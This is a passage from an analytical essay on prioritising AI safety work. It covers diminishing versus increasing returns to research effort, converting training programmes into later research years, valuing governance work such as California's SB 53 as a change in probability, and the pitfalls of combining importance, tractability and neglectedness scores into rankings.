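Some work has linear returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each load costs about the same. Running an existing safety test on a long list of models might be similar. For such work, the analyst should drop the neglectedness term and multiply importance by the share of the problem that each dollar solves. The reference entry *Diminishing returns* notes that Michael Dickens detected no diminishing returns in work on existential risk. This is weak evidence that returns are linear, because the benefits are so hard to measure that even a steep decline could go unnoticed.

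### Why a research field may be different

Feng argues that diminishing returns are a safe assumption when the benefits of the work are modular, additive and independent. Malaria nets are an example, because one household's net protects it whether or not a distant village has nets. Much research fits this description less well, because one person's work changes the value of another's.

A field may need a minimum number of people before ideas circulate. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, recall that Tasmania's people gradually lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In formal models, such losses occur when there are too few learners to pass on skills and recombine them. Similarly, a lone safety researcher has nobody to find mistakes or build on a half-finished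 result. However, the minimum is probably low in AI safety because researchers can draw on the large machine-learning literature.

Early work in a subfield may go into building shared tools and datasets that mostly benefit later researchers. If it takes ten person-years of software development before anyone can run a good experiment, those years produce almost no findings. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes the same point about charity. Somebody had to pay for GiveWell's research before donors could follow its recommendations, so the first unit of good cost far more than later ones.

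New methods can also open up problems that nobody could work on before. Lu and colleagues treated each noun in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers as an idea, and tracked how many were in active use. After each major breakthrough, the number grew along an S-shaped curve towards a higher ceiling. Someone who joins just after a breakthrough may therefore achieve more than someone who joined a smaller field just before it.

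Finally, some results are worth little until all the parts are in place. A bill with 49% of the votes doesn't become law. If any flaw in an AI system's goals could lead to disaster, a method that gets 90% of those goals right might prevent little harm. In such cases, early work contributes as much to the final result as late work, and the number of people already working on the problem doesn't by itself make the next person less useful.

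### The case for abandoning neglectedness, and the replies

The most thorough critics conclude from cases like these that the framework should have no neglectedness term. They argue that the intermediate quantities in the equation cancel, so we could learn just as much by estimating marginal value directly. They add that the equation leaves out how quickly returns diminish in a particular field. A huge problem such as global governance has far more easy sub-problems than a single parasitic disease, so its returns should diminish more slowly. Some fields also need a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which problems are easy. Above all, the critics think a person's fit for the work often matters more than crowding, and that even a brief look at the actual opportunities is better evidence than a headcount.

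Defenders answer the first objection with Cotton-Barratt's argument that the separate factors are easier to estimate. His model of problems of unknown difficulty also answers the point about results that arrive only at the end. Suppose a problem will take between 10 and 1,000 person-years to solve, and each doubling of effort in that range is equally likely to bring the solution. One more person-year adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of success after 20 person-years of work, and about 0.2 after 100. Expected value therefore grows logarithmically with effort, even though the solution comes all at once.

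This reply doesn't work when people know roughly where the threshold is, as with the cost of distributing a COVID-19 vaccine. If a project needs 200 people and will never have more than 100, one more person adds nothing.

80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales within a problem area, but thinks this is more likely within single organisations. It isn't sure that returns increase even in very small areas, because the first people to work on a problem also find out whether it deserves more effort. But *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that charities lack the mechanism that makes diminishing returns common among competing firms. A firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals, so it expands until its costs stop falling. A research field with increasing returns can't expand this way unless donors notice and fund it, so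 it could stay too small for years.

The best answer to the critics is a more general equation:

marginal value = I × g(R)

Here g(R) is tractability as Founders Pledge defines it (the share of the problem that one more person solves) when R people already work on the problem. Crowding now determines the point on the curve where the analyst measures tractability, rather than multiplying the score directly. Logarithmic returns make g(R) equal to k/R, linear returns make it constant, and S-shaped returns make it rise and then fall. This version covers all the critics' cases, but the analyst now has to estimate the curve's shape, usually from very little evidence.

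The 80,000 Hours equation gives the same answers if its tractability figure is R × g(R), estimated separately for each field at its current size. It gives wrong answers when the analyst, out of habit, assigns the same tractability to fields of very different sizes.

Another criticism is that the three factors understate marginal value even when returns diminish in the ordinary way. Suppose everyone in a village receives $2,000, which gives each person 9 units of benefit. A total of $3,000 would give 12 units, and $4,000 would give 14. Doubling the money adds 5 units, so an analyst might credit the next $1,000, half the increase, with 2.5 units. It actually adds 3, because the gain isn't spread evenly over the doubling. On a logarithmic curve, going from $2,000 to $3,000 brings ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2), or 58%, of the gain from doubling, which is 2.9 units.

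### When nobody is working on the problem

At R = 0, the term 1/R is infinite, so the equation gives the first person to enter an empty field infinite value. Tractability breaks down too, because any increase from zero is an infinite percentage increase. The usual repair is to add a constant, c, to the effort already there:

S = k × ln(1 + R/c), so the next person solves about k ÷ (R + c)

If k is 0.1 and c is 10 people, the first person in an empty field solves about 1% of the problem. The next person to join solves 0.5% in a field of 10 and 0.09% in a field of 100, so an extra person achieves 5.5 times as much in the smaller field. If c were zero, they would achieve 10 times as much. In a field of 500, c makes almost no difference to what an extra person achieves.

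The constant can stand for useful work by people outside the field, like the indirect effort in the section on counting. 80,000 Hours similarly assumes that the world already spends at least $1 million on any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. At $300,000 a year per person, that is about three people. An empty field would look ten times as good with a c of 3 as with a c of 30. An analyst whose ranking puts an empty subfield first should therefore check whether it stays first with a larger constant.

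Adding a constant makes the first person's value finite, but the curve still implies that this person achieves more than anyone who comes later. If the field needs a team or a tool before it can produce anything, the analyst needs a curve that starts flat.

### How the shape of the curve changes a ranking

Consider three equally important fields with 10, 100 and 300 people. One possible S-shaped curve for the share of the problem solved is

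S = R² ÷ (R² + 100²)

and the next person then solves about

2 × R × 100² ÷ (R² + 100²)²

The table compares this with logarithmic returns and a k of 0.1. All the figures are fractions of the whole problem.

| People in the field | Next person, logarithmic | Next person, S-shaped | Share already solved, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 90% |

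Under logarithmic returns, one more person adds ten times as much value in the field of 10 as in the field of 100. Under the S-shaped curve, one more person adds the most in the field of 100, 2.5 times as much as in the field of 10 and more than eight times as much as in the field of 300. The curve is steepest at about 58 people, so returns are already diminishing at 100. The field of 10 still ranks lower because it is on the flatter early part of the curve, where one more person adds no more than in a field of about 180.

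This order holds for one more person but can change for a larger group. A funder who could bring in 90 people would solve another 49% of the smallest field's problem by taking it from 10 people to 100, but only another 28% by adding them to the field of 100. The two choices are equally good at about 30 people. A job-seeker and a large foundation could therefore agree on the curve and rightly choose different fields. Several small donors could also reach that number together, but each would need some assurance that the others would give too.

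### What the economics of research shows

Economists have measured research productivity for whole industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that the number was rising while productivity fell sharply. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), a survey of the controversy, research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. One explanation is the "burden of knowledge": the more a field has discovered, the more newcomers must learn before they can add to it.

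However, Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, and returns have increased when measured in transistors. A commenter on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* calculated that each chip researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one did in the early 1970s, because each doubling starts from a far larger number.

For AI safety, the choice of measure has the opposite effect. If one research advance cuts the risk of a disaster from 8% to 4% and the next cuts it from 4% to 2%, each halves the risk, but the second removes only half as many percentage points. So even if researchers could keep halving the risk with the same effort, each halving would do less good than the last.

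The main recent challenge to Bloom and colleagues comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. It found that the average number of patents per unit of research input was rising, and found no systematic evidence that patenting had declined after accounting for research inputs. But the same growth in patents came with less firm growth than before. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, so this doesn't settle whether ideas are getting harder to find. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that if the constraint lies outside research, more researchers won't remove it.

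The same could happen in AI safety. A subfield might produce more good methods per researcher every year but reduce less risk because developers have stopped adopting them. An analyst should then revise the importance estimate by lowering the estimated chance that the methods will be used. Treating the decline in risk reduction as evidence that the easy problems had run out would steer newcomers away from questions they could still answer.

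Lu and colleagues studied the growth of a research field more directly. They found that research in computer science became more concentrated as the field expanded between 2017 and 2025. A measure of inequality in the keywords that papers used rose from 0.26 to 0.33, after decades of little change. When researchers switched between AI, systems and theory, 54% of the moves were into AI. The number of ideas in use also fell below its ceiling late in each cycle, modestly after the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 and severely after the transformer of 2017. Lu and colleagues argue that a breakthrough attracts so many people that they use up the variety of ideas from which the next would come. If they are right, a headcount can mislead in both directions, because five hundred people who all pursue one method leave little for the next person to add to it but may leave neighbouring questions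 almost untouched.

This evidence is hard to apply to a subfield of a few hundred people. Bloom and colleagues studied established industries, where the easy discoveries had often been made decades earlier, and the computer science study covers 3.7 million researchers. A small, new subfield may still have most of its easy problems left, or may lack the tools to attempt them. Changes over time also reflect several causes at once. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that people get better at finding ideas even as the ideas get harder to find, and that growth has usually accelerated over the long run. It is reasonable to expect diminishing returns in a large, mature field based on the economic evidence, but an analyst can't use it to predict whether the 30th person in AI control will achieve more or less than the 20th.

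### Signs of where a subfield is on the curve

An analyst can learn more from the subfield's own history. Suppose the total effort put into it has doubled every two years. If returns are logarithmic, each two-year period should produce roughly the same number of results. With square-root returns, the number would grow by about 40% each period. With linear returns it would double, and with increasing returns it would more than double. The analyst has to count results of similar worth, allow for the delay between hiring people and seeing their results, and again leave out progress that came from better AI models.

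The work recent newcomers do also helps show where a subfield is on the curve. If they spend most of their time building basic software and datasets, or if experienced researchers can name good projects that have stalled because they need one more person, the subfield is probably still on the rising part. Once newcomers can use existing tools on questions nobody has tried, it has reached the steep part. When several teams keep publishing nearly the same result, or newcomers take up problems that earlier researchers considered but chose not to pursue, returns have probably begun to diminish.

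In a subfield with many papers, the analyst can measure how quickly new ideas appear. Lu and colleagues counted an idea as established when at least ten papers used it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. A falling share of new ideas in a growing literature suggests the subfield is running out of them, though it may also mean people have agreed on what works. The method might suit interpretability, but it would find almost nothing in dangerous-capability evaluations, because that subfield has far fewer conference papers.

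A recent burst of progress in a subfield is an unreliable sign of what further effort will achieve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) predicts that each new generation of AI agents will advance research by itself for a while and then quickly meet diminishing returns. If safety research follows this pattern, a subfield will look more promising in the months after a new model's release than it will be for someone who joins a year later.

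These signs will seldom identify the curve with certainty, so the analyst can weight each curve by its probability. With the figures in the table above, the next person adds more value in the field of 100 than in the field of 10 only if the analyst is more than about 75% confident in the S-shaped curve. At 50% confidence, the next person adds about twice as much value in the field of 10.

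## Comparing governance and field-building with research

The curves in the previous section relate the effort put into a problem to the share of it solved. Field-building has no such curve because it has no problem of its own to solve. A training programme reduces risk only through the later work of the people it brings in. Governance has its own problems, but progress comes in jumps, when a law or agreement passes, and opponents spend money to block these measures. An analyst can still compare both with research by using one measure, the amount of risk that one more worker-year (one person's full-time work for a year) removes.

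The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, developed an earlier scale based on researchers' time. Its unit, the "quality-adjusted research year", is a year of present-day work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. A funder can use this unit to compare a student course with a workshop for professionals, but not to compare either with governance work, because the unit implicitly gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

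### Converting training into later work

The value of one staff-year of field-building is

E × Y × d × m

Here E is the number of people who enter the field only because of that staff-year, Y is the number of years each stays, d is a discount for delay and inexperience, and m is the marginal value of a year of the work they join. If E is 0.5, Y is 5 and d is 0.6, the staff-year produces 0.5 × 5 × 0.6 = 1.5 worker-years. Field-building then does 1.5 times as much good as spending the year on the work itself, provided the field-builder would have been as productive as an experienced researcher. If they would have been half as productive, field-building does 3 times as much good.

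Inexperience alone could justify a d of about 0.6. A 2026 model of early-career research, based partly on publication records from Norwegian universities, puts a new researcher's output at 30% of the average for the first two years, 70% for the next two and 80% after that, or 56% on average over five years. The Center for AI Safety values research 20% less for each year it is delayed, because people who join a fast-growing subfield early can influence its direction. Applying this discount as well as the one for inexperience reduces d to about 0.33 and the yield to about 0.8 worker-years, so field-building no longer produces more than a year of direct work by an experienced researcher. An analyst who expects research to become more valuable as AI models improve would raise d instead.

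The last term, m, depends on where people go. GovAI, a governance institute that also runs training programmes, reports that its alumni went to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. If half of a programme's entrants go on to do work worth 1 unit a year and half do work worth 4, m is 2.5. Some entrants' work may even have negative value. An analysis of 647 alumni of nine fellowships estimated that about 30 worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, where they may be speeding up the technology.

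### What the training programmes report

MATS gives researchers a mentor and a stipend for 12 weeks. ARENA teaches a five-week technical course in London. BlueDot Impact runs short courses, mostly online. Kairos runs a mentoring programme and supports student organisers. AI Safety Camp forms teams around research projects. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*.

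| Programme | Reported outcome | Evidence on what would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security | Alumni's own estimates |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 6 of 26 finishers had confirmed full-time safety jobs | All six had their offers before the course began |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates take "impactful roles" within six months | None given with the figure |
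| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations | None given with the figure |
| AI Safety Camp | 21 of 101 participants published on AI or AI safety for the first time afterwards | Arb Research judged that 8 of them had plausibly changed career |

These outcomes aren't comparable. BlueDot Impact has taught more than 10,000 people. If a quarter of them had moved into "impactful roles", that would be more than 2,500 people, over twice the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Either "impactful roles" include many jobs outside dedicated safety organisations, or the 25% applies only to some courses.

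The figures in the middle column cannot be used as E, because many of the people they count would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. If 20% of placements meet the first condition and half of those meet the second, ten placements add one person to the field.

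The 20% is close to the organisers' own estimate for BlueDot's 2022 alignment course. Of the people who took it, 18 were working roughly full-time on AI safety at the start and 123 were two years later. The organisers attributed only 20 of the additional 105 to the course, based on the career plans in people's applications and a later survey. The course cost £440 for each of about 340 students, or around £7,500 for each of the 20. Crediting it with all 105 would make it look about five times as effective.

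In a 2024 MATS survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests to Thomas-Walters that many were determined to enter the field anyway. In a later survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CVs. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a better CV may just help one good candidate get a job ahead of another. MATS (2026) treats the later survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

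Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to the audit that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner. The conversion can include this earlier entry as a separate term. If BlueDot's course brought the other 85 people into the field six months early, it added 42.5 worker-years before discounting, compared with 100 from the 20 new entrants at five years each. ARENA's participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks instead of five, which saves about 2.3 worker-years across 26 people. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, which the estimate of time saved doesn't include.

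Thomas-Walters proposes a better way to estimate E, which is to compare applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed, since selection scores near the cut-off barely predict who will do well. Researchers would check, mostly from public profiles, how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Single cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also measure the effect only on borderline applicants. A commenter who works with the bootcamp ML4Good objected that a cohort's top three people often matter more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may contribute little to their large impact.

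The denominator of E needs as much care as the numerator, because it should include mentors' time as well as staff time. Kairos had three staff in January 2026. Suppose its 80 placements took six staff-years and one in ten was a true addition to the field. E is then 8 ÷ 6, or 1.3. If its mentors also gave ten worker-years that they could have spent on research, E falls to 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5. Two programmes may also count the same person, since 21.5% of the 647 alumni mentioned above had done more than one fellowship.

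### Whether people or money are scarce

To compare field-building with research, a donor needs to know the cost of producing an extra researcher. Arb Research put this at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for AI Safety Camp, compared with about $80,000 to fund an existing researcher for a year. MATS is more expensive. A fellow's stipend and computing budget alone cost $27,000, so each extra researcher costs at least $54,000 if half the fellows would not otherwise have become safety researchers, and at least $270,000 if this is true of only a tenth.

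The cost-effectiveness of training depends on who pays the researcher afterwards. Suppose it costs $40,000 to train one extra researcher, and the five years of work assumed earlier, multiplied by the 0.6 discount, count as three worker-years. If a company or university pays the salary, each worker-year costs the donor about $13,000. If the donor also has to pay a salary of $80,000 a year for five years, each worker-year costs about $147,000, and hiring an existing researcher is cheaper. Training more people is therefore a good use of money only when the field has funding or jobs for them.

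According to a spring 2026 review of talent constraints, 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships this year, although many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review found shortages of senior researchers, research managers, experienced operations staff and field-builders. Money is available, but only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute it, and they lack the time to pursue every promising opportunity. It is less clear whether the field is short of founders and leaders, since the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

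MATS reached a similar conclusion from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Senior researchers can supervise only a few people each, so organisations hire those who need almost no supervision. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, because experienced engineers are better at spotting poor AI-written code. In governance, many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, and they can't learn it from reading alone.

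Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would rise nearly sixfold in three years while the number of researchers would about double. The gap suggests that something other than lack of interest limits the field's growth, though some of the new applicants may not be qualified.

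Suppose 100 senior researchers can each supervise two juniors, and 1,000 capable people want the 200 places. Training another junior then adds nobody to the field, so E is zero however good the course is. Recruiting another senior researcher adds that person's work and two more junior places. If each junior does half as much as a senior researcher, the recruit adds the work of two senior researchers instead of one. A programme that turns experienced managers or officials into AI safety staff could be worth far more than we would estimate from its placement numbers.

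Most of this evidence comes from a handful of organisations, several of which run or fund training programmes. A better test would use records of how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail. Thomas-Walters has suggested this as a follow-up to the audit.

### Estimating governance as a change in probability

Governance work can be very valuable even if no law has passed, as long as it makes a good law more likely. Its value is the change in the probability of an outcome multiplied by the value of that outcome. If an institute works on several possible laws, the value of its work is the sum of these products, and blocking a harmful law counts in the same way.

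California's Senate Bill 53 is a good test case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which created an opportunity for a narrower bill. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

A hypothetical funder in early 2025 is deciding whether to pay for ten worker-years of drafting, research and advocacy for this bill. The funder first needs to estimate the law's value on the earlier scale, where AI carries 100 units of risk. Perfect tests for dangerous capabilities were worth 18 units if developers were certain to act on them. If the law makes developers five percentage points more likely to act, it would be worth 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 units with perfect tests, or 0.36 if present tests are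 40% as good. Incident reports and protection for employees might bring the total to 0.5. The remaining figures are also invented.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that the legislature passes the bill | 80% |
| Chance that the governor then signs it, without the extra work | 50% |
| Chance that the governor then signs it, with the extra work | 62.5% |
| Change in the chance that the bill becomes law | 50% − 40% = 10 points |
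| Value of the law if it works as intended | 0.5 units |
| Chance that it stays in force and the state enforces it | 70% |
| Share of the benefit that no other law would have brought | 70% |
| Expected value of the work | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 units |
| Value per worker-year | About 0.0025 units |

Splitting the probability into steps also shows where effort would help most. Raising the chance of passage in the legislature from 80% to 90% would have made the law only five percentage points more likely, because the governor was the main obstacle.

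The ten-point change is the weakest number because nobody can observe it, even now. The bill's success doesn't mean any one group deserves all the credit. Newsom's experts shaped the bill, advocacy groups supported it and Anthropic endorsed it, so giving each full credit would count the same law several times. Before deciding, the funder could look at how similar bills had fared and ask legislative staff what would change the governor's mind. If the evidence supported only a one-point change, the work would be worth a tenth as much.

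The value of governance work also depends on the timing of political openings. Suppose there is a 25% chance of an AI accident that makes legislators willing to act, and that having a bill ready would then raise its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. Preparing the bill now raises its overall chance of passing by five points, even though it will probably go unused.

Opponents change the arithmetic more fundamentally. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. A simple model of such a contest puts the chance of winning at

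A ÷ (A + B)

where A is what supporters spend and B is what opponents spend. With $2 million against $10 million, another $1 million for the supporters raises their chance from 16.7% to 23.1%, or 6.4 points. If they had started with only $1 million, the same addition would have brought 7.6 points. Halving existing support thus makes new money about 1.2 times as effective, whereas the usual neglectedness term would make it twice as effective. And if the opponents respond with another $5 million, the chance returns to 16.7% and the supporters have gained nothing. A count of governance staff therefore can't show how neglected a campaign is unless the analyst also counts the other side.

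All three kinds of work can now be compared in the same units. Suppose people have put 300 worker-years into evaluations. With the earlier importance of 9.6 units and a k of 0.1, the next worker-year removes 9.6 × 0.1 ÷ 300, or 0.0032 units. The SB 53 work removes 0.0025 units. If a training programme sends half its entrants to each, m is about 0.0028, so a staff-year that produces 1.5 worker-years removes 0.0042 units. These figures are too close to rank, because the change in probability and the number of entrants could each be wrong by a factor of ten.

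### Governance or technical work

People who would rank governance first point out that safety methods do nothing until somebody uses them. Suppose existing methods could remove 60% of the risk, but there is only a 20% chance that developers will use them. The expected reduction in risk is then 12%. Raising the chance of use to 30% would increase that reduction to 18%, while improving the methods so that they could remove 70% of the risk would increase it only to 14%. Governance can also address dangers that alignment research can't, such as a government seizing power.

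Governance work might also give safety researchers more time. If a law or agreement delayed dangerous systems by six months, the roughly 600 people in technical safety could do 300 more worker-years of research. A worker-year of governance that made such a delay one percentage point more likely would be worth three worker-years of research, counting only this benefit. This assumes the delay applies to every developer. If it held back only the most careful ones, others could catch up and the delay might make things worse.

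The case for technical work starts from the same multiplication. If reliable methods would remove only 10% of the risk and developers already use them 80% of the time, making the methods one percentage point more effective reduces risk eight times as much as raising their use by one point. Legislators also need technical methods they can require. A law that demands proof that a model isn't deceptive would achieve little, or amount to a ban, if nobody can supply the proof. And technical results are harder to undo than laws, which a later government can repeal or a court can strike down.

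Governance workers also find it harder to learn from experience than researchers do. One governance grantmaker argued in 2026 that even people who work directly in advocacy get little feedback about which of their actions helped, and often disagree about which ones did. A campaign can also backfire, for instance by leading to a weak law that removes the pressure for a stronger one.

For an individual, being eligible for the jobs can matter more than all of this. Many governance jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. A machine-learning researcher who can't meet those conditions may contribute much more in a technical job, even if governance has the higher average value. Likewise, someone with ten years' experience in a legislature may contribute much more in governance, whatever the averages, because governance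 organisations struggle to find such people.

The case for governance over technical research is strongest where good methods exist but companies lack a reason to pay for them. Protecting a model's weights from theft is a plausible example, because a legal requirement could make companies spend far more on it than a grant would. Technical research has the stronger case on problems such as detecting deception in very capable models, where even a willing regulator would not yet know what to require.

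## Combining the estimates into a ranking

A funder choosing among interpretability, evaluations, governance and field-building has to put all four on one scale. The table below does this with illustrative inputs. Importance is a share of all AI risk, tractability is the share of the problem solved per doubling of staff, and R is the headcount in FTEs. The headcounts are higher than the 2025 figures given earlier, to allow for people that count missed.

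| Subfield | Importance | Tractability | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 6% | 10% | 150 | 4.0 |
| Field-building | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 3.8 |
| Interpretability | 10% | 5% | 250 | 2.0 |
| Governance | 20% | 4% | 500 | 1.6 |

The score is importance × tractability ÷ R, in units of one hundred-thousandth of all AI risk. For evaluations, this is 0.06 × 0.10 ÷ 150 = 0.00004, or 4.0 units, which is roughly the share of all AI risk that one more person would remove with a year's work. Strictly, the formula should use k, which is the share solved per doubling divided by 0.69. This would make all the marginal values about 1.44 times higher but wouldn't change the order.

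Field-building's score uses the previous section's conversion of one staff-year of training to 1.5 worker-years of later work. If the people it brings in spread evenly across the other three subfields, each worker-year is worth the mean of those subfields' scores, about 2.5, so field-building scores 1.5 times that, or 3.8.

Governance ranks last even though solving it would remove twice as much risk as solving interpretability. Twice as many people already work on governance, which cancels that advantage, and it is slightly less tractable.

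These inputs imply that doubling the evaluations workforce would remove 0.6% of all AI risk. If AI carries a 10% chance of human extinction, one more evaluator lowers that chance by about 0.0004 percentage points. A reader who finds either figure absurd has reason to revisit the inputs before looking at the ranking.

### How easily the order changes

The figure of 250 interpretability researchers leaves out many academics. Silva found that work on interpreting and understanding models made up 32.5% of safety papers in 2025, and most conference papers on safety have no known link to a safety organisation. A broader count might well reach 1,000. The table shows how that count, and other changes a reasonable critic might propose, would affect the ranking.

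| Change | Evaluations | Field-building | Interpretability | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 people in interpretability | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Tractability of evaluations is 5% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Tractability of governance is 10% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| A staff-year of training yields 0.8 worker-years | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| All trainees go into evaluations | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

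With four times as many people, interpretability falls clearly into last place. Halving the tractability of evaluations puts evaluations level with interpretability and leaves field-building first, even though field-building's score has fallen.

Field-building's rank depends mostly on the other subfields' scores. If each staff-year produces 1.5 worker-years and trainees spread evenly across the other three subfields, field-building scores half their total. It therefore comes first whenever the best of the three scores less than the other two combined. In the original ranking, evaluations scores 4.0 and the other two total 3.6, so field-building narrowly misses first place. A training programme has a much stronger case if it can steer trainees towards the best subfield.

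### Using ranges instead of single figures

Suppose an analyst is 80% confident that each importance and headcount figure is right to within a factor of two, and each tractability figure to within a factor of three. The 80% ranges for interpretability would then be about 1.7% to 15% for tractability and 125 to 500 for headcount. The count of 1,000 is outside this range because it is based on a broader definition of who works on interpretability.

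Multiplying the three factors of error gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, but a twelvefold range is too wide, because all three errors are unlikely to be large and push the score the same way. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the combined factor, f, comes from

ln f = √((ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) = 1.47

so f is about 4.4. The 80% range is then 0.9 to 17 for evaluations, 0.5 to 8.7 for interpretability and 0.4 to 7.0 for governance.

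These ranges overlap heavily. Evaluations has a 71% chance of truly ranking above governance and a 67% chance of ranking above interpretability, while interpretability has only a 55% chance of ranking above governance. For 90% confidence in any of these orderings, one score would have to be about eight times the other, and none of the gaps in the original ranking is that large. If the broader count of 1,000 people in interpretability is right, however, the gap between evaluations and interpretability is exactly eightfold, and that ordering reaches about 90% confidence.

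Field-building has no stable place in the ranking. The previous section's assumptions gave anywhere from 0.8 to 3 worker-years per staff-year, so its score could be anywhere from 2.0 to 7.6 even if the other three scores are exactly right.

Errors that affect two subfields equally don't change their order. If the headcounts for evaluations and governance were both wrong by the same proportion, the chance that evaluations ranks higher would rise from 71% to 74%. The increase is small because tractability accounts for more than half of the uncertainty (measured as variance in the logarithms). An analyst with a week to spare should therefore work on the tractability estimates rather than the headcounts.

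A 67% chance is still worth acting on for someone who must pick one subfield and has no other information, but job-seekers usually have some. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, so a twofold difference between subfields matters much less than whether a job-seeker finds work they are unusually good at.

### Adding scores that should be multiplied

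Many rankings use scores from 1 to 5 instead of quantities, and some add the scores. Suppose a subfield scores 5 for importance, 5 for neglectedness and 1 for tractability, because nobody knows how to make progress. Its total is 11, which is higher than the 9 of a subfield that scores 3 on everything. Multiplying the scores gives 25 and 27, which puts the subfields in the right order but still makes the intractable one look almost as good.

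Adding the scores is correct when they are logarithms, as they are at 80,000 Hours. For example, a problem scoring 12, 4 and 6 and another scoring 8, 8 and 6 both total 22, so they are equally good. Multiplying the scores gives 288 and 384, which wrongly makes the second look a third better.

Engineers have the same problem with risk matrices, which combine ratings such as severity and likelihood into one level of risk. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes one standard method that multiplies ranks from 1 to 10 and another, used for cars, that adds ranks. The car method is easier to justify because its ranks are roughly logarithmic. Krisper objects to both because a rank shows only that one thing is higher than another. Replacing "high risk" and "low severity" with 3 and 1 makes it look reasonable to multiply them, even though the numbers contain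 no more information than the words.

A reader can spot this error by asking what one extra point means. If the author can't say whether it stands for 20% more or ten times more, neither the sum nor the product of the scores means much. Replacing each score with the quantity it stands for, then multiplying those quantities, fixes the error.

If O'Brien and colleagues had added their importance and tractability ratings instead of multiplying them, the same five sub-areas would have come top, in the same order apart from one tie. The two methods agree here because average ratings near the top of a five-point scale hardly differ, so this example doesn't show that adding is generally reliable.

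Averaging logarithmic scores can also mislead an analyst. Suppose there is a 10% chance that doubling the staff would solve all of a problem, which scores 8 on 80,000 Hours' tractability scale, and a 90% chance that it would solve 0.1%, which scores 2. The average score of 2.6 corresponds to solving about 0.2% of the problem, but the expected share is about 10%, which scores 6. Averaging the scores here understates tractability fiftyfold, and the error is largest for work that has a small chance of a very large success. 80,000 Hours avoids this by averaging the outcomes first and scoring the result.

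### Counting one fact three times

A neglected subfield scores well on neglectedness. It can also look important, because the problem is still serious when nobody has worked on it, and tractable, because nobody has tried the obvious ideas. The analyst then counts one reason for choosing the subfield, its neglectedness, three times.

Suppose one subfield has 20 people and another has 200, a tenfold difference in neglectedness. If the analyst also doubles the smaller subfield's importance estimate because the problem remains untouched, and triples its tractability estimate because so many easy projects are left, its advantage grows to 60-fold. If returns are logarithmic, dividing by R, the number of people, already accounts for the easy projects.

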